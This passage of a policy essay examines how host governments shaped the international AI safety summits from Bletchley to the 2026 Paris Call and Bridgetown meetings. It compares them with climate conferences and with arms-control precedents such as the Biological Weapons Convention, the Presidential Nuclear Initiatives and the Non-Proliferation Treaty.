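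Sunak emphasised uncertainty, asking how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", according to ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*. Three years later the AI Security Institute was still "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, and a committee of MPs complained that Britain had no definition of unacceptable harm and no risk thresholds. Such uncertainty makes it hard to decide how powerful a model should be allowed to be. But the same committee found that Britain had no legal right of access to models, no mandatory reporting of incidents and too little protection for whistleblowers, Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reported. Parliament could fix all three without knowing at what point models become dangerous, and the information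 it gained would help it identify that point.

Finally, a host that seeks a binding agreement can fail in public. Denmark did in 2009, when many people hoped the Copenhagen climate conference would produce a treaty but governments only took note of a political accord. Even a voluntary summit carries some of this risk. A week before the Bletchley summit, the Institute for Government reported that the US vice president, Kamala Harris, had confirmed her attendance only that day and that von der Leyen had not yet confirmed hers, but Sunak could still claim success with a short declaration.

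Burnham has accepted more of this risk than most hosts by naming his compact a year in advance. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, says he wants G20 members to sign it, but Downing Street hasn't said whether it would be legally binding. He starts at a disadvantage because all the G20 members, including Britain, have just endorsed the Carolina Principles. Under the compact, existing national bodies could carry out the independent checks he wants. A new international regulator would be much harder to reconcile with what his government accepted in North Carolina.

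### What hosts ask of others and require at home

| Host | What it asked for abroad | Law at home by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Openness from developers, quick incident reports, independent checks | No frontier AI law; the AI Security Institute tests models with companies' consent |
| France | Independent tests and the ability to shut models down | EU AI Act, with the Commission supervising the most powerful models |
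| South Korea | Safety frameworks that developers publish (2024) | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, with low fines and a grace period |
| India | Voluntary initiatives and wider access to AI | Guidelines of November 2025 that advise against a new AI law for now; binding rules on labelling AI-generated media |
| China | AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" | Binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023 |

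The gap is widest in Britain. Labour, the governing party, promised "binding regulation" of the companies that build the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, ministers were supposed to have a draft bill ready by the end of 2024 and a consultation in autumn 2025, but neither had appeared by spring 2026. The government's legislative programme that May contained no AI bill, but did include a bill to let companies test AI products under relaxed rules (Mondaq, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that his plans gave no new powers to regulators,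 no timetable and no obligations to developers.

Burnham wants guardrails that British law does not yet provide. He wants developers everywhere to report incidents quickly, but the cybersecurity bill before Parliament puts reporting duties on organisations such as utilities and data centres. Polo said that if ministers extend the bill to AI incidents, the duty might fall only on the victims. Burnham also wants independent experts to be able to check on developers, but British regulators can neither test a model before release nor block it. A parliamentary human rights committee complained about this in September, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The MPs who listed the gaps in British law want a new regulator with power to pause high-risk training. Another MP, Alex Sobel, has introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but it lacks government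 support and is unlikely to get far, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

France is in the opposite position. Its developers have legal duties, which came from the EU rather than from France's summit, and which the French government had tried to soften. Now that Mistral has to follow these rules, France gains if foreign rivals accept similar ones, which gives it a commercial motive to support binding rules. This may be partly why Macron wants to make market access depend on the principles of the Paris Call.

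South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after it co-hosted the Seoul summit, although legislators had worked on earlier versions for years. Developers who train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP have to assess and reduce its risks, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law also exempts AI used only for defence or national security. South Korea's law shows that a host can legislate for frontier AI without waiting for the United States or China, at least if the law requires little of companies.

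India's domestic policy resembles what it asked of other countries. Its guidelines rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and the binding rules it has added cover the use of AI to make images, sound and video. In China, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A host can therefore regulate strictly at home and still keep foreign inspectors out. In February 2025 the government of Switzerland, the next host, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and asked for a draft law by the end of 2026. The convention doesn't cap the abilities of AI models, but Switzerland at least accepts in principle that rules on AI can have legal force.

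### Whether the motive matters

A government that hosts talks for prestige may still have to produce something worthwhile to get it. Signatures and a group photograph may be enough on the closing day, but years later people judge the host by what remains. Britain's reputation as a host rests largely on its AI safety institute. The American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV. Other governments can use the British institute's tests and methods whether Sunak founded it out of fear or ambition. A sincere host may achieve nothing if nobody with frontier models listens to it.

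The search for investment is a more worrying motive than prestige. A government that hopes an AI company will build a data centre has a reason to avoid publishing bad news about that company's models. Prestige can give a host a reason to publish it, since exposing a serious fault may earn respect. Most hosts have several motives, so it helps to know which is strongest.

Spending after a summit is one clue to whether a host wants safety or attention. A host that wants attention has little reason to keep funding work that few people notice, but Britain still pays for the International AI Safety Report and coordinates the network of institutes. This evidence is ambiguous, because the work also brings Britain expertise and influence, and MPs hope to build an export industry on it. A government's willingness to give up credit is a better clue. Sunak's wish for a regulator in Britain and Xi's choice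 of Shanghai both suggest an interest in status. A host concerned mainly with safety would support a useful body in another country's capital and would accept a confidential agreement to share incident reports, even though it couldn't announce the agreement publicly.

The G20 may provide a harder test of a host's motives. Suppose Washington agrees to sign the Manchester Compact only if Burnham drops independent checks on developers. He could accept and have every leader's signature, or keep the checks and go ahead with what The National calls a "coalition of the willing". His choice alone wouldn't reveal his motive, because a host seeking status would probably accept, but so might one worried about safety who hoped to keep the United States involved. If Parliament had already given the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models, that would be better evidence, because it would risk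 a quarrel with the companies, bring Burnham little glory abroad and require no other government's consent.

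## How far the host shapes what is agreed

A host draws up the guest list, the agenda and usually the first draft, but it cannot make anyone sign. In *The Power of the Chair* (2010), the political scientist Jonas Tallberg explained how a chair with little formal authority can still change the outcome of a negotiation. He studied chairs in the European Union, world trade talks and UN environmental conferences. At most AI summits the host government also provides the chair, so his theory covers much of what a host does.

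### What a chair knows and controls

Governments in a negotiation have a reason to hide how much they would concede, because the others would hold out for all of it if they knew. If they all understate what they would concede, they can miss an agreement that each would have preferred to failure. A chair can help because governments will tell it things in confidence that they would not tell one another.

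Suppose two governments are negotiating how strict a text should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The first would accept anything up to 6 but claims that it cannot go above 3. The second would accept anything from 4 upwards but insists on 7. Their stated positions don't overlap, but a chair who has heard both real limits knows that any text between 4 and 6 would pass and can propose one. The chair also chooses where in that range the proposal falls, so one who wants a strict text can propose 6 rather than 4. In Tallberg's account, a chair can use the same information to broker a deal and to tilt it towards its own preference.

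The chair's second advantage is control over procedure, which includes deciding which items come first, who joins small-group meetings, whose draft everyone works from and when the discussion ends. Presenting a single draft late is especially effective, because delegates with a few hours left can accept or reject it but can hardly write another.

Governments know that the host can shape what is agreed, so they protect themselves. They rotate the chair among themselves, or they insist on consensus, which lets any of them block a text it finds unacceptable. They can also stop confiding in a chair they distrust, which leaves the chair knowing no more than anyone else.

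AI summits have no standing rules of procedure, so hosts have more freedom than the chairs Tallberg studied, but their guests also lose less by walking away. One refusal does not block the text. For example, five governments might accept texts up to strictness levels of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If all of them must consent, the text can be no stricter than 2. If each signs for itself, the host can publish a text at 5 with three signatures or one at 8 with only one. The host chooses how much support to give up for a stricter text. Managing the meeting well cannot raise any government's limit, though persuasion or a frightening incident might.

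### Copenhagen and Cancún

Two UN climate conferences suggest that a host's management might affect whether governments reach agreement. Governments failed to adopt an agreement in Copenhagen in December 2009, when Denmark presided, but nearly the same governments adopted one in Cancún in December 2010, when Mexico presided. Kai Monheim compared the two in *How Effective Negotiation Management Promotes Multilateral Cooperation* (2015), drawing on interviews with participants and organisers, and attributed part of the difference to the hosts.

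The Danish government had worked on a compromise text with a small group of countries. *The Guardian* published a leaked version on the second day, and many developing countries concluded that the real negotiation was going on without them. The climate ministry and the prime minister's office had also pursued conflicting strategies. In the second week the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, took over the chair from Connie Hedegaard, who knew the UN process much better. He then brought fewer than thirty leaders together to draft an accord, and President Barack Obama settled the last points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. When Rasmussen presented the result to the whole conference in the middle of the night, Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan and a few others objected that they had had no part in it, which was enough to prevent its adoption under the consensus rule.

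In Cancún, the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, presided throughout. Her team had spent much of 2010 consulting governments from every bloc, including those that had blocked the accord in Copenhagen. She assured delegates that there was no secret Mexican text and kept informal meetings open to them. She appointed pairs of ministers, one from a richer country and one from a poorer one, to look for compromises on the hardest subjects. She presented her own text only on the last day, and most delegates applauded it. Bolivia still objected, but Espinosa ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared the text adopted.

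Both hosts used the tools Tallberg describes, including a small drafting group and a late text. The Mexican hosts could use these tools because governments trusted them enough to say what they would accept. Espinosa's ruling also depended on who was objecting, since she could hardly have overruled the United States or China.

Other things had changed between the two conferences, however. Hardly anyone expected a treaty in Cancún, so there was less to disagree about. Governments feared that a second failure, after Copenhagen, would end the UN process. Most heads of government stayed away, which left ministers and officials free to bargain without a leader's reputation at stake. The United States, China and India also moved closer to agreement on how countries should report their emissions. Much of the substance was ready, because the Cancún agreements took over the main elements of the Copenhagen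 accord.

Monheim claims only that good management makes an agreement more likely where the interests of powerful states leave room for one. The comparison supports his view that management affects whether governments adopt a text. It gives much less reason to think that a host changes the text's content, since the Mexicans won consent for emissions pledges very similar to those that had failed under the Danes.

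### Four summits and four agendas

The host of an AI summit needs only some of the participants to sign its statement, so the summit cannot fail in the way the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit did. The host's influence therefore shows in what the statement covers, how it is worded and who signs it.

| Summit | Title and agenda | Main text | Treatment of severe risks | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
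| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit: misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it | Bletchley Declaration | The main subject; names "catastrophic" harm | 28 states, including the US and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit: safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders' declaration and ministers' statement | Ministers describe severe risks and plan thresholds | Leaders of 10 states and the EU; ministers of 27 states and the EU; not China |
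| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit: public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | Notes earlier safety commitments; no passage on catastrophic harm | 61 states, including China; not the US or the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit: "people, planet and progress", with seven working groups | New Delhi Declaration | Secure and trustworthy AI in general terms; no thresholds | 86 states, including the US and China |

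Rishi Sunak's most disputed decision as host of the 2023 summit was to invite China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation, but Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and signed the declaration. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to discuss testing models before their release. The separate guest lists allowed him to get a general statement that rivals could share and to hold a more practical discussion among governments that already cooperated.

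South Korea and Britain widened the agenda in Seoul but kept severe risks on it. Ministers gave examples of what could make a risk severe, such as a model that gives real help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon, or one that evades human oversight. They agreed to work on thresholds for such risks before the Paris summit. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement, although a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed the commitments for companies.

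The thresholds did not appear in the Paris statement. France had made safety one topic within a much larger programme, and the statement deals mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The British government said it declined to sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The United States objected instead to overregulation, as J.D. Vance's speech made plain. A stronger passage on security might have won over Britain without addressing the American objection, so the French organisers had no obvious wording that would have satisfied both.

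India organised its summit around development. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, while others covered skills, science, inclusion and economic growth. The summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year, an awkward week for Chinese officials to travel, but both China and the United States signed the declaration.

From Bletchley to New Delhi, the number of signatory states tripled while severe risks went from the main subject to a minor one. This is consistent with hosts weakening the texts to gain support, but the later hosts also invited far more countries, so the number would have grown under almost any mild text. The Seoul ministers' statement does not fit the trend, because it was more specific about severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration and had almost as many signatories, although China was no longer one of them.

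The hosts clearly decided what the summits were about, but their effect on who signed is harder to find. The United States signed in Bletchley and Seoul but refused in Paris, and the change of president in between explains the refusal better than anything France did. Under the same new president, it then signed in New Delhi. Both the host and the text had changed by then, and it is impossible to say which mattered more.

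### The Paris Call

France convened governments and companies again on 9 November 2026, so two meetings under the same president, Emmanuel Macron, can be compared. The November meeting was much smaller, with around 50 people taking part, many by video. It took place on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference. Macron was following up a discussion between G7 leaders and AI executives at Évian on 17 June.

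The subject had changed as well. In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signatories refer to the Seoul commitments, the Norwegian-Finnish call and a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. They give particular attention to loss of control over AI systems and to the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hardly any of this was in the statement France drafted in February 2025. The host was the same, so the hacking incidents of the intervening months and the smaller guest list better explain the change.

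The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) contains three groups of promises. In the first, governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. In the second, signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, overseen by those authorities. This promise has little effect in a country whose authorities have set no standards. The third group concerns warnings. Signatories want to classify incidents in the same way and share information about serious ones, and governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

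The text is qualified in several places, probably where somebody resisted. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. They will be able to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use, but this excludes copies that other people have downloaded. The signatories promise only to recognise the importance of the danger that users will remove safeguards from openly published models. They will also explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

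Attending the meeting was separate from signing the text. ABC Color listed the leaders of eight countries besides France as participants: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the UN and the OECD also took part. Al Bayan noted in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU writes the AI rules that France has to follow.

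A chair who sums up a discussion can make it sound more unanimous than the signatures suggest. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the six states that signed at first (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), together with ten companies and four civil society groups. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but were not on the list. ABC Color counted executives from seven companies at the meeting, three fewer than signed, so some signatories had not attended. Macron nevertheless wrote on social media that he had obtained commitments "from all" on three priorities, as Stanciuc reported.

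The Dutch government's copy, dated a day later, lists nine signatory states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. These are the nine countries whose leaders took part, so someone may have mistaken the attendance list for the signatories. Alternatively, Britain and Sierra Leone could have signed overnight. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Andy Burnham joined the discussion and thanked Macron for his work. The entry for Japan is almost certainly wrong, because ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, explained on the same day why his government had stayed out. The Dutch copy also omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company that is one of the ten on the Canadian list.

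The copies differ in one important word. In the French and Dutch versions, the participants agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification. The later promises do not depend on the word, and either version could be the earlier draft. Still, governments that had supposedly signed the same text published different accounts of whether they had agreed that verification was urgent.

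Japan's case shows that a host can lose support by moving fast. Tokyo received the schedule only in the second half of the week before the meeting, according to UA.News' *Japan's Takaichi calls for international AI cooperation*. That was enough time to arrange a video call with the prime minister but very little to clear a text with several ministries, whereas Mexico had a year of consultations. Kihara did not blame the timing, however. He said that the government was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that there could be various ways to make frontier AI safe, including different forms of oversight. She also promoted the Hiroshima process, which Japan started in the G7 in 2023, and said that Japan wanted to hold its own AI summit soon. That plan gave Japan a reason not to commit itself to another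 host's text.

More states signed after the meeting. Head Topics reported that 17 states and ten developers had endorsed the call by about 20 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among them. Leaving a text open can add signatories without another negotiation. The French presidency described the call as the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies for an international response. Sixteen companies had already made commitments in Seoul, so the claim is true only in the sense that states and companies had now signed a single text.

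### Bridgetown

Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a meeting with no declaration to sign. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the hosts wanted to narrow the gap between the growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them. The meeting also opened discussion of António Guterres's proposal for a framework to manage AI risks. One of the hosts had therefore proposed the idea that the guests came to discuss, an advantage that few of Tallberg's chairs have.

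Reports of attendance range from about 150 people to more than 250. The lower figure, from Head Topics, is a forecast made in the days before the event. People could attend in person or online, and a count that included everyone who connected would be higher. The advance guest list is also weak evidence of who came. Even if everyone on it attended, the Chinese guests were experts, who could take ideas back to Beijing but could not accept them on the government's behalf.

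Guterres announced the hosts' own call at the close, as allAfrica (2026) reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. No guest had to approve the wording, so the hosts were free to ask for independent oversight and to warn of a race to the bottom on safety standards. WAM reported that Guterres had raised both points in his speech that day.

Such a statement gives no information about anyone else's position. The UN and Barbados could have published a text at 10 on the scale used above. The 61 signatures in Paris in 2025 showed at least that 61 governments could accept a mild text. Bridgetown produced no comparable information, unless governments made pledges of their own or take up the framework later. The form did suit the timing, because Guterres was leaving office within weeks and a negotiation among many governments would have continued after he left.

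### Where a host's influence stops

No host has found a way to bind a power that stays away. France was able to bring the US Treasury secretary into the discussion on 9 November, but it could not get his government to sign. The UN can offer every state a seat, but the United States and China decide for themselves how much taking part matters to them.

Hosts also lose control of their work when the next host takes over. Britain and South Korea left France a plan for thresholds, and France was free to put jobs and investment ahead of it. Sunak lost office within two months of the Seoul summit, and his co-host, President Yoon Suk Yeol, was facing impeachment by the end of the year. Neither could hold his successors or the French organisers to what ministers had agreed.

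The AI summit series has no permanent staff who could have kept a record of the thresholds and asked each government what had become of them. Each host builds a team that learns who matters in other governments, and then most of the team returns to other jobs. UN climate conferences also change hosts, but the Danish and Mexican hosts, though very different, worked with the same secretariat in Bonn and from the same negotiating texts.

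Some governments try to influence a later meeting before it begins. Burnham is already preparing for the Manchester Compact that he wants from the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street said that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and would share its expertise with other countries. If those governments start using the British material, Burnham will have a draft for them to consider a year early. The United States, which will preside in Miami, can still ignore it.

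### Five choices about the series

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford considered how to reduce these problems. They set out options for hosting, a secretariat, participants, the agenda and the frequency of meetings, and each option has drawbacks.

| Choice | Main options | What is gained and lost |
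|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Volunteers, a planned rotation, or two or more hosts together | Volunteers bring money and energy but can change the subject; a rotation is predictable but may reach a government with little interest |
| Secretariat | None, a small team shared by successive hosts, or a permanent office, perhaps inside an existing organisation | Staff preserve knowledge and follow up promises; they cost money, and governments will argue over who employs them |
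| Participants | A few leading AI states and companies, or a much wider group | A small group can be specific; a large one has a better claim to speak for the people affected |
| Agenda | Advanced AI only, AI in general, or separate tracks for each | A narrow agenda protects safety from crowding out; a broad one gives more countries a reason to come |
| Frequency | Every six months, every year, or less often with working meetings in between | Frequent summits keep up with the technology; longer gaps leave time to prepare something worth signing |

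The host's choices depend on one another. A broad agenda does less harm if a secretariat looks after the safety work between summits, and a wide guest list is easier to manage if a smaller group can meet separately, as it did on the second day at Bletchley. Separate tracks look like a sensible compromise for the same reason, since developing countries could discuss access to AI while states with frontier developers, or with institutes able to test their models, worked on thresholds. But leaders might attend only the track that produced good news, and countries outside the technical track might see it as a private club.

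A permanent office would do most for continuity, but deciding where to put it would be difficult. Washington would probably object to the UN, China is not a member of the OECD, and a secretariat in London would make other governments suspect that Britain was running the series. A team from the previous, current and next host countries, like the G20's troika, would avoid that dispute. In 2024 it would have brought British, Korean and French officials together when somebody needed to turn the ministers' plan into a proposal. It would not have stopped Macron from choosing other priorities, but his officials would have had to tell their colleagues that they were dropping the thresholds.

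Frequency may matter least. A host that has nothing to build on will not do much better with eighteen months than with nine.

### Shared hosting at the military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea have tried shared hosting for talks on military AI. In February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit, they held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Around 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed its non-binding call to action. South Korea led the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Spain held the third in A Coruña in February 2026.

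All three meetings in this series kept to the military use of AI, and each text built on the one before, from a call to action to a "Blueprint for Action" and then "Pathways to Action". Between summits, the Dutch government set up an international commission of experts to advise on the subject. In 2024 the two founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, also took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which adopted their resolution by a large majority. Hosts who expect to be involved in the next meeting have a reason to leave it something usable. The narrow subject must have helped too, since it left a new host less room to bring in jobs or investment.

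Sharing the host's role can also make it unclear who is responsible. Türkiye and Australia both wanted to host the 2026 UN climate conference, and agreed that Türkiye would provide the venue in Antalya and the presidency while Australia led the negotiations. *Guterres Laments COP31 Outcome* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the conference ended without an overarching agreement. Guterres blamed governments for a lack of ambition, and one failure is not enough to show that the division of roles contributed. The case still suggests that co-hosts should settle in advance which of them can make the final offer.

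Shared hosting did not keep the great powers behind the agreements from the military AI talks. In Seoul, 61 states endorsed the blueprint, including the United States but not China. Later, in A Coruña, 85 countries took part but only 35 signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

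## What arms control and nonproliferation show

Governments have exchanged promises about weapons for far longer than about AI, so there is a record of which ones they kept. For the AI summits, the relevant questions are whether promises hold when nobody inspects and whether loose early talks lead to obligations that somebody checks. *AI and Arms Control* covers attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern agreements, so the five cases here are a small selection. The Biological Weapons Convention and the landmine treaty bind their parties but involve little or no inspection. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives and the Helsinki Final Act were political promises. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had inspectors from the start, but for two decades they looked mainly where governments told them to.

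### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain started the talks on biological weapons in 1968 by proposing to deal with them separately from chemical weapons, which armies valued more, and it presented a draft treaty a year later. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon unilaterally gave up American biological weapons, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The United States and the Soviet Union, which co-chaired the disarmament conference in Geneva, then settled the text, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972.

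Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention may keep biological agents only of the types and in the amounts that peaceful purposes justify. A laboratory can therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and whether it breaks the treaty depends on how much it grows and why. The British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate an alleged attack, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped that provision. A party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, but the five permanent members, which could themselves be suspects, each have a veto there.

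The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries, violated it. In the early 1970s its leaders expanded their secret programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior weapons scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. As in the payoff example, a government that expects the other side to cheat has little reason to comply.

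In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson could not investigate in the city until 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the biological weapons programme existed. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on the same day. By then Western governments had learned the programme's true size from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

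The United States destroyed its biological weapons, and most other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention probably never had any. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s even though it was a party. The ban still had some effect. No government now claims a right to these weapons, and when Washington and London confronted Mikhail Gorbachev about the Soviet programme in 1990, they could accuse him of breaking a treaty.

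Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed for more than thirty years. In 1986 the parties agreed to send one another yearly information about laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but for many years fewer than half of them did. They began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages that provided for declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it that July, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Coe and Vaynman later described the same problem in general terms. In July 2026, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter) noted that the convention still had no effective verification mechanism.

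The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so governments are left to accuse one another of violating it. The U.S. State Department (2025) devoted sections of its compliance report to China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it. A trusted inspectorate could have tested both sets of charges and cleared any government that had done nothing wrong.

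Of the five cases, this one most resembles AI. Both technologies are mainly civilian, companies hold much of the knowledge, and the same equipment has both permitted and forbidden uses. AI is harder to restrict in one respect, because the United States and China both want better AI, whereas Nixon gave up weapons his generals hardly wanted. It is easier in another, because a frontier training run needs a large data centre, while a weapons laboratory can fit in an ordinary building.

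### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for use on a battlefield or at sea, and challenged the Soviet Union to do something similar. He did this without a conference or a host. According to Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (2018), the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons, take the others off surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of gravity bombs by about two thirds. Gorbachev largely matched this eight days later. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that Bush added further measures on 28 January 1992 and that Yeltsin replied for Russia the next day.

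The American and Soviet governments acted without a treaty mainly because negotiators could not have finished one in time. After the attempted coup of August 1991, both worried about who controlled the warheads scattered around the disintegrating Soviet Union, and a group in Azerbaijan had tried to seize some.

Sokov and Potter put the cuts at no fewer than 25,000 weapons on both sides together, deeper than any treaty has achieved, and most of those weapons no longer exist. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* gives a lower figure, perhaps 17,000 withdrawn from service. The estimates may cover different things, but the presidents described the cuts only as shares and never gave a starting figure that would settle the matter. Russia has said since 2004 that it reduced Soviet tactical weapons by 75 per cent, which is hard to interpret without the original total. If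 an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 in 1991 is right, about 5,000 remained by the early 2000s.

The two governments also disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said some naval weapons would go into "central storage". The Americans took this to mean somewhere far from the ships and submarines, while the Russians took it to mean any store run by a particular department of their defence ministry, including some at naval bases. From 1997 Russia and NATO exchanged percentages, but they stopped after the Kosovo war of 1999. The United States finished its cuts in 2003, five years late. In 2004 Russia called its own cuts "almost complete", then announced six months later that it no longer considered itself bound, although it apparently went on cutting. In 2018 it said the initiatives were still fully relevant.

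The promises mostly held without inspection, probably because both governments wanted to be rid of these weapons anyway and so had little to gain from cheating. The exchange of promises gave each leader political cover and made the cuts faster. This case is weaker evidence that an unverified promise can restrain a government that would rather go ahead.

The initiatives did not lead to verified obligations either, although Gorbachev's reply to Bush proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons. Washington was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union dissolved within weeks. An informal offer is quicker to accept than a treaty, but the other side still has to want it. In 2013 President Barack Obama suggested that the United States and Russia cut their long-range warheads by about a third through a joint declaration, and Moscow refused unless they also discussed missile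 defence and other weapons.

The lack of a treaty later became a problem. The U.S. State Department (2023) was still assessing Russia's conduct under the initiatives more than thirty years after Bush's speech. Nobody outside Russia knows exactly how many tactical weapons it has. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, called Russia's larger stock of these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage".

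Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could use the same method for AI, with each announcing a step and inviting the other to match it. It would suit goals they already share, such as keeping AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It would suit limits on frontier models much less well, because most of the models belong to private companies, whereas Bush could order his own navy to unload its warheads.

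### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland began campaigning at the UN in 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. The General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution in 1961, and the United States and the Soviet Union later drafted most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but the treaty doesn't provide for inspectors to check whether they do.

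For the first two decades the inspectors worked rather like auditors. A government declared its nuclear material and where it was kept, and the inspectors counted the material, checked the seals and cameras, and compared the results with the government's records. If the figures agreed, the inspectors could report that the country had not diverted any declared material to weapons. The system offered little protection against a country that left something out of its declaration.

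IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared fuel in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search the whole country. They discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in several ways, including in buildings at Tuwaitha that the earlier inspectors had not entered. The earlier inspectors had counted the declared fuel correctly, but the reassurance they gave was misleading because governments had given them such a narrow job.

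The IAEA's member governments took six years to agree on a general remedy. Pressure grew during that time when North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste. The Additional Protocol of May 1997 requires a state to declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples, in which tiny particles can reveal past nuclear work. States have to accept the protocol separately. More than 140 have done so, but some of those that cause the most concern have not, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

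In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today. Three of those, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspections are only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. American protection of allies, pressure on suppliers and the cost of a bomb also discouraged governments from building one, and many parties to the treaty would have kept their promise without inspections.

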